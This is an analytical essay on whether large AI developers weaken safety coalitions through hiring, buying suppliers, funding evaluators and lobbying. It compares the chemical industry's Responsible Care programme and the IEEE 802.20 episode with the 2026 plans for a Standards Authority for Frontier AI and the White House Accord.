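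Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to run waste-reduction programmes, for example, but set no targets for how much to cut. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and reported it to the association. No outsider had to check the reports, and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

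King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. They estimated normal emissions for a plant of each size and line of business, then measured how far each plant was above or below that level. They combined the plants' scores into a single score for each company.

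Members were dirtier than similar non-members when the programme began. This may be adverse selection, in which the worst firms have the most reason to join because membership makes them look like the rest. In the main comparisons, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade and improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme existed.

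King and Lenox are careful about the claim that Responsible Care members did worse than other firms. The gap stopped being statistically significant when they controlled for all fixed differences between companies, but that test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it had little power to detect a difference. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly. The evidence that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster than other firms is stronger than the evidence that it made them worse.

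A coalition that asks little of its members can be very stable. Members of Responsible Care benefited from the programme's good name without having to change much, so they had little reason to leave, and a dominant firm that disliked strict rules would have had no reason to break it up. A full membership list is therefore weak evidence that a safety coalition is effective. The Frontier Model Forum resembles the early Responsible Care programme in that its members judge their own compliance and its public terms contain no penalty for failing to comply.

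King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry runs to inspect its own plants. The institute twice showed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry was also much smaller than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between its companies, so it is hard to say how much of the institute's success came from the threat of the regulator. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need informed outsiders who can impose penalties, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

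By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and a compulsory security programme that outside auditors verified, according to an industry representative quoted in the student newspaper Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from King's own business school, Tuck, says a federal government report credited the research with a direct role in the reform. If so, two academics with public emissions data did more to strengthen the programme than a decade of peer pressure among its members. Their research was possible only because the law already required every large plant to publish what it released.

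## Does hiring a coalition's key people weaken it?

No study shows that anyone has broken up a safety coalition by hiring its people, but hiring has shifted influence between members of technical standards groups. One AI developer's purchase of half a shared supplier also drove away several of the supplier's other customers. Either could weaken a safety coalition, because it often relies on a few experts and outside bodies that all its members trust.

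A dominant firm could hire the people who represent other members or run the coalition's office. It could hire staff from the outside evaluators that members share, who test AI models or audit developers' safeguards. It could also buy a company that supplies several members.

None of this pays a member to leave, but it can make staying less valuable. In the earlier four-member example, simultaneous offers fail because getting two members to leave would cost the outside firm 20, and the coalition's collapse is worth only 15 to the firm. If the firm first buys the laboratory that checks the members' threat reports, members trust the reports less. Sharing is then worth 6 to each of them instead of 10, so getting two to leave costs 12. The firm makes a profit if it paid less than 3 for the laboratory.

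### Engineers who take their contacts with them

The best evidence on hiring comes from American mobile phone standards. *Social Capital for Hire?* (Dokko and Rosenkopf, 2010) followed the engineers who attended two committees of the Telecommunications Industry Association between 1991 and 2000. The attendance lists covered 936 meetings and 2,187 people. They showed 150 changes of employer, and patent records showed another 151.

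Dokko and Rosenkopf scored each firm, and similarly each engineer, by how often they sat in meetings with other firms' representatives, with the best-connected firm each year scoring 100. They measured a firm's influence by counting the formal projects that included its patents and the draft documents its employees edited. A firm can earn royalties on patents in a standard, and an editor has some control over the wording.

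Firms that hired well-connected engineers became better connected and gained influence on both measures. The gain was smaller for firms that already sent several people to the same meetings, probably because the new engineer's contacts overlapped with those of existing staff. One engineer who had recently changed jobs told the researchers that his new employer knew he had the connections to push through favourable standards.

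The effect was modest, though. The published estimates imply that hiring one standard deviation more of these contacts raised a firm's own score by only about 1.2 points. They also imply roughly 50% more projects containing the firm's patents. For the average firm, which had 0.16 such projects a year, that is about one extra project every 12 years.

Firms that lost engineers did not clearly lose influence. Dokko and Rosenkopf suggest that former employees could even help their old firm, by reassuring their new employer about the old firm's patents. Editors are probably an exception, because an editor who changed jobs kept the editorship. About 6.3% of the people who moved were editors, compared with 2.7% of those who stayed.

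Something similar could happen in a safety coalition if the person drafting a shared threshold for biological risk took a job at another member firm and kept drafting it. The coalition would keep all its members, but the hiring firm would have more say over the rule. This may not split the coalition unless the other members come to think the rule favours one firm.

The study has some limits as a guide to AI. People who attend the same meetings don't necessarily trust each other, and the committees wrote compatibility standards, which every member wanted to see finished. The association also gave each firm one vote, however many people it sent, so a firm could hire persuasive engineers without gaining any votes of its own.

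### Consultants who voted together

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional body behind the Wi-Fi standards, had a working group, 802.20, that was writing a standard for mobile broadband. Participants voted as individuals, so a firm could gain votes by hiring them.

The chip designer Qualcomm submitted a proposal in October 2005, according to Urgent Communications' *A Battle Royale* (2006). By January the group was considering only a joint proposal from Qualcomm and the electronics company Kyocera. An Intel engineer then complained that at least 20 consultants were improperly voting as a bloc, which IT World Canada reported was in Qualcomm's favour. The proposal still won majorities in March and May. The group's chairman, Jerry Upton, later disclosed that he was a Qualcomm consultant. Fierce Network reported an estimate that Qualcomm controlled between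 two-thirds and three-quarters of the votes.

The IEEE's standards board had been reviewing the group for months. In a memo of 5 May, reproduced in *Update on IEEE 802.20* (Mills, 2006), the board said it was concerned that participants' disclosures of whom they worked for were "materially incomplete" and that the group had become dominated. On 8 June it suspended all the group's work until October. The two main reasons, according to *Status of 802.20* (Mills, 2006), were that the group had become unusually contentious, with three appeals pending, and that a preliminary investigation had found a lack of transparency, "possible 'dominance,'" and other irregularities.

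Intel was not neutral, because it backed a competing mobile broadband standard. Qualcomm accused Intel and Motorola of stalling 802.20 to protect that standard. RCR Wireless News' *Qualcomm, Intel trade barbs over 802.20 suspension* reported that it was hard to tell which accusations were legitimate and which reflected the companies' market positions. The board still acted on the complaints. In September it announced new officers, new balloting committees and stricter disclosure of affiliations, according to TMCnet, and the group could then resume work.

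If the complaints were right, Qualcomm was trying to control the group and had no reason to want it to collapse. The group still lost several months because other members no longer accepted the group's votes as fair. A firm that gains a majority through hiring may therefore damage a coalition it wants to keep.

A dominant firm could not gain a majority on the Frontier Model Forum's board by hiring people, because each member company has one seat. The Forum's own staff are easier to hire away, since a large developer could easily outbid such a small organization. The Forum doesn't seem to have lost its director this way. Chris Meserole, whom it appointed as its first executive director in 2023, was still in the post in mid-2026. If a director did leave, the members could appoint another, but the new director would need time to earn their trust, as would whoever leads the planned Standards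 Authority for Frontier AI.

### Buying a supplier that rivals share

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on "superintelligence". Scale organised large numbers of people to label and write the data that developers use to train models. It worked for most of the leading developers and helped them test their models' performance, according to Fortune (2025).

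Google, Scale's largest customer, spent about $150 million there in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue, and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) that within days of the news of Meta's deal with Scale, Google was talking to Scale's competitors and planning to leave. Microsoft was also pulling back, and Elon Musk's company xAI was looking to leave.

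These customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products to work on, and feared Meta would learn their plans. Meta's stake carried no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), but this evidently didn't reassure them.

Meta's deal was only one of the reasons OpenAI and Google left Scale. Just after the deal was announced, OpenAI's finance chief said the company would keep working with Scale. Days later OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing the work out, but said it had started to do so before Meta invested (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). Google had also been spreading its work among more suppliers for over a year. Meta's investment probably made them leave faster.

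Meta's rivals could easily replace Scale. Handshake, a Scale competitor, saw demand for its services triple overnight, its head told Reuters. Scale therefore had more to lose from the deal than Google did. Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all stayed in the Frontier Model Forum, so the dispute over a shared supplier didn't spread to their cooperation on safety.

An evaluator would be harder to replace than a data supplier, because few organisations can run demanding tests on the most capable models. If one developer bought a half stake in an evaluator, the others would probably stop sending it unreleased models, even if the buyer never looked at their results. The coalition would then lose a source of test results that all its members trusted.

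A buyer can close a supplier to everyone else, as OpenAI did when it bought Neptune, a Polish company. Neptune's software helped researchers track a model's progress during training, and OpenAI had used it for more than a year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) cited a report that OpenAI paid less than $400 million in stock. Neptune (2025) told its outside customers that it would switch off its hosted service on 5 March 2026, three months after the deal was announced, and delete any remaining data. It promised not to pass customers' content to OpenAI.

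Few of those customers were direct rivals of OpenAI. TechInformed lists Samsung, Roche and HP. Parameter, a weaker source, adds Poolside and InstaDeep, which develop models on a smaller scale than OpenAI. Neptune also published instructions for switching to several competing products, so the closure was mostly an inconvenience.

OpenAI handled Promptfoo differently. Promptfoo makes software that tests AI applications for weaknesses such as jailbreaks and data leaks, and its project page lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy the company and build the technology into its platform for AI agents. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep the software open source and to support many companies' models. OpenAI has since published a guide to help users of its own evaluation service move to Promptfoo, so it evidently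 wants people to keep using the software.

The licence protects rivals better than the promise does, because anyone may copy the existing code and develop a separate version if OpenAI neglects the features they need. The tests also run on the user's own computer, so a rival using Promptfoo doesn't have to show OpenAI its prompts. Scale's customers had to hand over their secrets to use the service, which is why a change of ownership alarmed them much more.

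### People who move between developers and evaluators

Many of the people who check AI developers used to work for them. Elizabeth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's testing institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the British government's equivalent institute.

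Nobody seems to have counted how many people move between developers, government institutes and evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Without that count, we cannot tell whether developers hire more people from evaluators than they lose to them.

A developer could easily damage a small evaluator by hiring its staff. METR lists fewer than 30 technical staff on its website, so losing five or six of the most experienced could set its work back by months. Outsiders would find it hard to identify the motive, since developers need the same skills for their own safety teams. No public report describes a developer hiring an evaluator's staff to weaken it.

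Hiring can also strengthen a coalition. Dokko and Rosenkopf argue that job moves create new connections between firms without necessarily destroying the old ones, and that these connections help firms across an industry act together. Someone who has tested models at METR and then joins a developer knows how the tests work and whom to call about a strange result. Someone who moves from a developer to an evaluator can likewise help the evaluator ask better questions. But the same contacts can make people less willing to criticise their old colleagues.

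Some of the most important job moves were protests. Several OpenAI employees who wanted more focus on safety founded Anthropic in 2021 (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*). Anthropic could not have lured them away, because it did not exist until they left. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control much more capable AI, resigned and wrote that safety had come second to products. He joined Anthropic later that month.

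Anthropic gained from Leike's move, but he said he left OpenAI because of how it treated safety work. In a list of departures, his move might look like poaching. Such departures did not prevent cooperation either, since Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025. Former colleagues may have found it easier to arrange the tests, although nobody has shown that they did.

### Who pays the evaluators?

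A developer can also gain influence over evaluators by paying them. According to Tarantola's *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*, Anthropic was offering outside bodies money to build safety tests in 2024. The sums are now much larger. In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI company that the consultancy Accenture had bought in March, as its first "embedded" evaluator. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's, and can watch models during training as well as test the finished product.

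Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can also evaluate other developers. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

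Accenture doesn't need the fees. ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $18.72 billion, so $200 million a year is less than 0.3% of its annual revenue. Its other business with Anthropic may be a bigger problem for its neutrality. The two companies have had a commercial partnership since 2025 to bring Anthropic's Claude models to Accenture's clients, and a harsh report on Claude could hurt those sales.

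METR has gone further than most to avoid such ties. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Barnes had earlier written that METR was open to donations from some lab employees, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. METR still accepts free use of developers' models, and it can't examine a company from the inside unless the company agrees.

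*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, argues that the evaluators are too close to Anthropic. It wrongly says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. According to the announcement, each company expects to invest at least that much in building capacity. Some of Anthropic's share will presumably go to Accenture, but neither company has said how much.

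The piece also says that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky and Amodei are indeed married, but METR's website doesn't settle the funding claim, because its list of funders doesn't name Open Philanthropy but ends with "many others". Even if the claim is true, a foundation grant gives Anthropic much less control over METR than a contract would.

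Contracts have given developers some control over what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October 2026, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence the month before. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but didn't seek to approve the full text of reports.

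OpenAI's handling of a report on the July hack of Hugging Face suggests that a company can change a report substantially without a veto. According to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian account of the Reuters story, OpenAI altered the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main conclusions had stayed the same, but readers would still struggle to judge how much the changes in emphasis had softened the report.

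Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out the clearer terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and access to many internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly challenge any redaction. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, has narrower access and needs approval to publish. Anthropic said its work with Faculty was still at an early stage and that Faculty had more limited publication rights than METR.

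METR, which takes no money from Anthropic, therefore has more freedom to publish than Faculty, whose work Anthropic pays for. Anthropic says this is because new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship. This is plausible, but it also means an evaluator has to please the developer to gain more freedom. Nobody seems to have compared the findings of evaluators that developers pay with those of evaluators they don't, so there is no good measure of how much bias, if any, the payments cause.

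Developers also worry that evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals, the fear that drove customers away from Scale. According to Reuters, one remedy under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If this applies only to individuals, METR could send other people to OpenAI, but the six at Anthropic are already a large share of its staff. If it applies to whole organisations, a developer could keep an evaluator away from its rivals by hosting it.

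## Has a large AI developer split a safety coalition?

Nobody has shown that an AI developer paid or pressured another to leave a safety coalition. Two episodes in 2026 come closest. Over the summer, the leading companies agreed on much of a plan for testing new models, but by the end of September most had signed a looser agreement that an opponent of the plan had reportedly drafted. Earlier in the year, the US Department of Defense broke with Anthropic over limits on military use and signed with OpenAI the same day.

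### The plan for a testing body

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test the most advanced models before their release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokerage firms under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would fund the body and Washington would back it. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The tests would look for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and biology, and for deceptive behaviour.

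Developers would start by volunteering their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could offer a model in the American market only if it passed. The rules would cover frontier models from any country, open or closed, but not the systems of start-ups and universities. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, the body could also slow the whole industry down if necessary.

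This safety standard could cost developers money, because they might have to delay a profitable model. Hassabis thought companies would want to take part anyway, because being tested would mark a lab as important. Predictability may have appealed to them more, because the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 a month earlier had shown developers that the US government could shut down a leading model overnight.

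Within a day, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan. Elon Musk, the most guarded of them, called it "a good starting point for discussions". His support mattered because xAI was the only major developer outside the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic's Dario Amodei liked the direction but had argued in June for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

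The companies therefore had only a partial common position in July. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about Washington's role in it. Nobody had signed anything or committed any money, so a company could still leave without breaking a promise.

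The same month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, backed a public letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Anthropic, which keeps its models' weights private, did not sign it. This is poor evidence of a split, because developers had already disagreed about open weights for years. Nvidia had a commercial interest in the letter's success, since it sells chips that people use to run open models.

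The letter suggested where opposition to Hassabis's plan might come from. His tests would apply to open models too, and a developer can't recall an open model after publishing it. Failing a test would hurt a company that gives its weights away at least as much as one that could release a restricted version to paying customers.

### How the White House order stalled

The Trump administration had already turned down a stricter scheme. In May, Trump scrapped a planned executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review, after a last-minute call from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises him. Trump later signed a slimmed-down version. The Wall Street Journal reported both decisions in a story that Hindustan Times ran in mid-September as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*.

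On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. Around the same time, the administration was circulating a draft order that called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

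By 28 August the order had reportedly stalled. The White House was also considering a ban on Chinese open models, despite protests from Nvidia and other technology companies (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). A week later, Constantin (2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*) relayed a report that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had called Trump about the proposed regulator. Neither option being considered for the regulator would have put the government in charge.

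The Wall Street Journal story gives the fullest account of the opposition. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk each spoke to Trump separately. They worried about who would sit on the new body and thought it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They said they preferred the administration's light-touch approach. Trump did not approve the plan, which frustrated some of his officials.

Musk's change of position is the closest this episode comes to a member leaving the coalition. He publicly welcomed the plan in July, and within about two months he was helping to stop it. But he had only ever offered it as a basis for discussion, and nobody has reported that Meta or Nvidia gave him anything. His stated worry was also reasonable for xAI, which competes with all three companies he thought would gain power.

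The plan depended on the government's backing, so Meta and Nvidia needed to persuade only the president, not each of the plan's supporters. This made the government the pivotal member, as in the four-member example. Both sides had access to it. Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration, Altman had repeatedly attended fundraisers with Trump, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Trump and his affiliated organisations. Better access alone therefore doesn't explain why the opponents won.

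The order might have failed without their calls. Sacks had defeated the stricter order two months before Hassabis published his plan, and in September Trump declared that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". Vice-President JD Vance was suspicious for a different reason, saying it felt like a Trojan horse when so many frontier companies begged the government to regulate them.

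Meta, Nvidia and xAI avoided a regulator that their competitors might have dominated. The plan's supporters lost the legal backing that could eventually have made the tests compulsory. Some officials told executives that consensus was hard to build while the industry was divided and chief executives kept contacting Trump directly. If the government acts only when the whole industry agrees, any large company can block a rule by objecting, much as one ally can block a decision under NATO's unanimity rule.

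### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

After the order stalled, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of a report by The Information. Pressure on the companies was rising. Researchers who had quit Anthropic and Google DeepMind were publicly warning that AI could kill vast numbers of people, and on 12 September Amodei called for slower development. Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him, while Huang called the warnings irresponsible.

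On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that had grown out of Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Nine days later, The Information reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

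The working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In 李's account, it would have four main tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's testing centre. The centre already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex models. The Authority's enforcement powers were also unclear, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

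The people under discussion for the Authority's senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, who had advised Trump on AI. Elizabeth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Hiring Barnes would give the Authority an expert whom many developers trust. But if the job were full-time, METR would lose its founder, which could weaken it as an evaluator even if the coalition meant well.

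Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face the first round of assessments. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough, and the Authority would set the threshold. This helps explain why some companies distrusted the plan. A firm outside the first group would escape the early costs but have little say in rules that might later apply to it. Some people in the industry feared that the Authority would become a barrier to entry, and the head of the Canadian developer Cohere had already accused the big American labs of forming a cartel.

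The plan had shrunk since July. Microsoft and xAI had endorsed Hassabis's version, but neither was among the three planners. The plan had also lost government backing, and with it any early prospect that passing the tests would become a legal requirement. These losses all came before the White House Accord existed.

The Authority had probably not opened by early December. The September reports describe a plan with its main posts unfilled, and the companies' target extended into 2027. Accounts of the companies' meetings with officials in the first days of December don't mention its opening, but this is weak evidence because the accounts are short.

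### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's story about the Authority, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page commitment on the safety of frontier models. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia.

The idea came from Zuckerberg, according to a source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). The week before, he had discussed AI regulation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles that the main companies could accept, and sent round a draft before the meeting with Trump. *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (NDTV, 2026) adds that Huang helped to bring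 in other companies.

Politico confirmed the story with five people who knew about the meeting. Two of them said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text (Stan, 2026, *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*). Meta declined to comment. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was a start and something the whole industry could agree on.

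Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the Accord's four layers of control at length. Each company promises to:

1. monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
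3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the controls too
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive the reports

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might make sense to make these steps law one day. The Accord has no penalties and originally had no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

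AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Anthropic, for example, had announced its arrangement with Accenture's Faculty before it signed. The article also quotes academics who doubted that self-policing would be enough, and Amodei, who said on the day that the mechanism for dealing with AI's risks was "still under discussion".

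On 3 December, officials met the six companies and agreed on a timetable. CNA reported that, by 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date.

The dates make the Accord easier to judge because outsiders can check whether a company has named an auditor. They will find it harder to tell whether the auditor has enough access or may publish its findings, since evaluators' contracts differ widely on both.

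### A weaker rival to the Authority?

One reading of these events is that Meta and Nvidia first blocked the stricter plan and then offered its supporters an easier one. The order of events fits, and so do the people. Two of the three executives who had complained to Trump about a regulator were the Accord's main promoters, and the third signed it. The terms are looser too:

| | Standards Authority, as planned in September | White House Accord |
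|---|---|---|
| Companies | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | The same three, plus Meta, Nvidia and xAI |
| Who writes the standards | A separate body with its own leaders | The companies, at regular meetings |
| Outside checks | Auditors that the Authority certifies, and perhaps its own tests | An auditor or evaluator that each company finds for itself |
| Safety incidents | Common rules for reporting them | Not among the four layers |
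| Government's role | None | Trump signed it, and officials follow its progress |
| Penalties | Undecided | None |

But all three planners of the Authority signed the Accord, and nobody has reported that any of them dropped the Authority in return. As written, the two are compatible. The Accord obliges each company to find an independent auditor, and the Authority would certify auditors, so the Accord could create customers for it. They overlap in the Accord's regular meetings, where the companies are supposed to write standards that the Authority would otherwise write.

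The earlier example of a safety rule for six firms helps show what would count as damage. Each firm that follows the strict rule loses 10 and gives all six firms 3 each. Suppose the Accord is a light rule, and each firm that follows it loses 2 and gives all six firms 1 each. The six firms together gain 24 if the three planners follow the strict rule and the others do nothing, and the same if all six follow only the light rule. They gain 36 if the planners keep to the strict rule while the other three follow the light one.

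On these invented numbers, the Accord is a clear improvement as long as the planners don't relax. But each planner would gain 6 by dropping to the light rule on its own, and having signed the Accord might make that easier to defend in public. Supporting the rival reading therefore requires evidence that at least one planner has done less since September than it would have done without the Accord.

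The little evidence available suggests that Anthropic has not split a safety coalition. Two weeks after signing the Accord, it announced terms with METR that go further than the Accord requires. If the Authority hasn't launched by mid-2027, that would be evidence for the opposite view, although it could also mean that the three companies couldn't agree on its powers.

### A wider group?

Another reading is that the Accord brought in companies that the stricter plan had never had, or had lost. Its membership supports this:

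| Company | Hassabis's plan or the draft order | Planning the Authority | Signed the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hassabis proposed the plan | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Endorsed the plan | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Agreed in part, but wanted a federal agency | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Welcomed the plan, then opposed the regulator | No | Yes |
| Meta | Opposed the regulator | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Opposed the regulator | No | Yes |
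| Microsoft | Endorsed the plan | No | No |
| Amazon | No reported position | No | No |

xAI is the most useful addition, because it had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum and so had made no promises to other developers there. Meta belongs to the Forum but had resisted the regulator. Before September, neither had accepted a common commitment to outside audits of its safety controls, at least not one that the other large American developers shared.

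The group is broad partly because it requires so little of its members. Every member of the chemical industry's trade association took part in Responsible Care, but researchers could find no effect on emissions. Nvidia is best known for selling chips, and controls on frontier models probably cost it less than they cost a company whose whole business is such models. The Accord would deserve more credit if Meta or xAI appointed an auditor whose findings could embarrass the company, and published the results.

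The Accord also lacks two of the Forum's six members, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing. So did the heads of AMD and Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon is known to have given a reason. They may have disliked the text, wanted time for their lawyers to read it, or thought it was mainly meant for other companies.

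Their absence doesn't mean they have left the wider effort. On 4 December, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. Microsoft and Amazon sent executives, as did Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) says the companies helped to write the principles, which are not meant to shape regulation. Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI work in August, was the principles' best-known supporter in the industry and said he would spend more time on policy. A company can now easily belong to several of these groups, so joining one is poor evidence that it has abandoned another.

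### The government's choice?

The best explanation of the facts is that the administration chose a voluntary agreement over a regulator, and the companies accepted it. Trump declined to create the regulator and told its supporters to sort things out themselves. Days after news of their plan came out, he signed the Accord. His officials had helped with the text, and they now set the dates.

On this account, signing was an easy choice for the three planners. Refusing would have annoyed a president whose government could restrict their models, and would have left Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the only companies in the room with him. Signing changed little for them, since they were already doing some of what the Accord required. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they preferred the Accord to the Authority.

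Meta and Nvidia still bear some responsibility, because their chief executives helped form the government's preference. Each of the three readings is partly true. A government already reluctant to regulate heard objections from three powerful executives, rejected a plan that their rivals supported, and then adopted an alternative that two of the executives had put together.

The blocking of Hassabis's plan still falls short of a split in the sense used here. The coalition behind the plan had a partial common position and no members, and most of the companies that blocked the plan were not part of it. The coalition lost the chance of compulsory tests, but nobody took a separate deal to give them up. It is probably best described as a coalition that failed to form in its stronger version and may still form in a weaker one.

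### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, both members of the Forum, tested each other's models under a separate arrangement. This doesn't seem to have weakened the Forum. Its members agreed that testing was worthwhile but had no common rule about testing a rival's models, so the two companies didn't break one.

Both companies gained information that would have been hard to get alone. Anthropic had pointed out weaknesses in OpenAI's models. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered far more of them and got more wrong. Because the companies published their results, other developers could learn from them for free.

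The arrangement also survived a commercial dispute, when either company could have ended it. Before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. Wired reported at the time that Anthropic would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

The legally binding version that the companies negotiated in 2026 would be harder to abandon in a quarrel like that. It might also be worth more to them than anything they share through the Forum, which could give them less reason to put effort into the larger group. There is no sign of this so far. Both companies are still Forum members, and they are planning the Authority with Google.

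### One-to-one agreements with governments

In July 2023, seven AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, took a loose common position by promising the White House that they would let outsiders test their systems before release. By August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before release, according to hey.paris, a comparison of national institutes.

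A developer may find it easier to show an unreleased model to a government than to a competitor. The institute got early access, and the two companies got advice from testers who could draw on the government's knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. The other developers didn't obviously lose anything, but they had no right to see the results.

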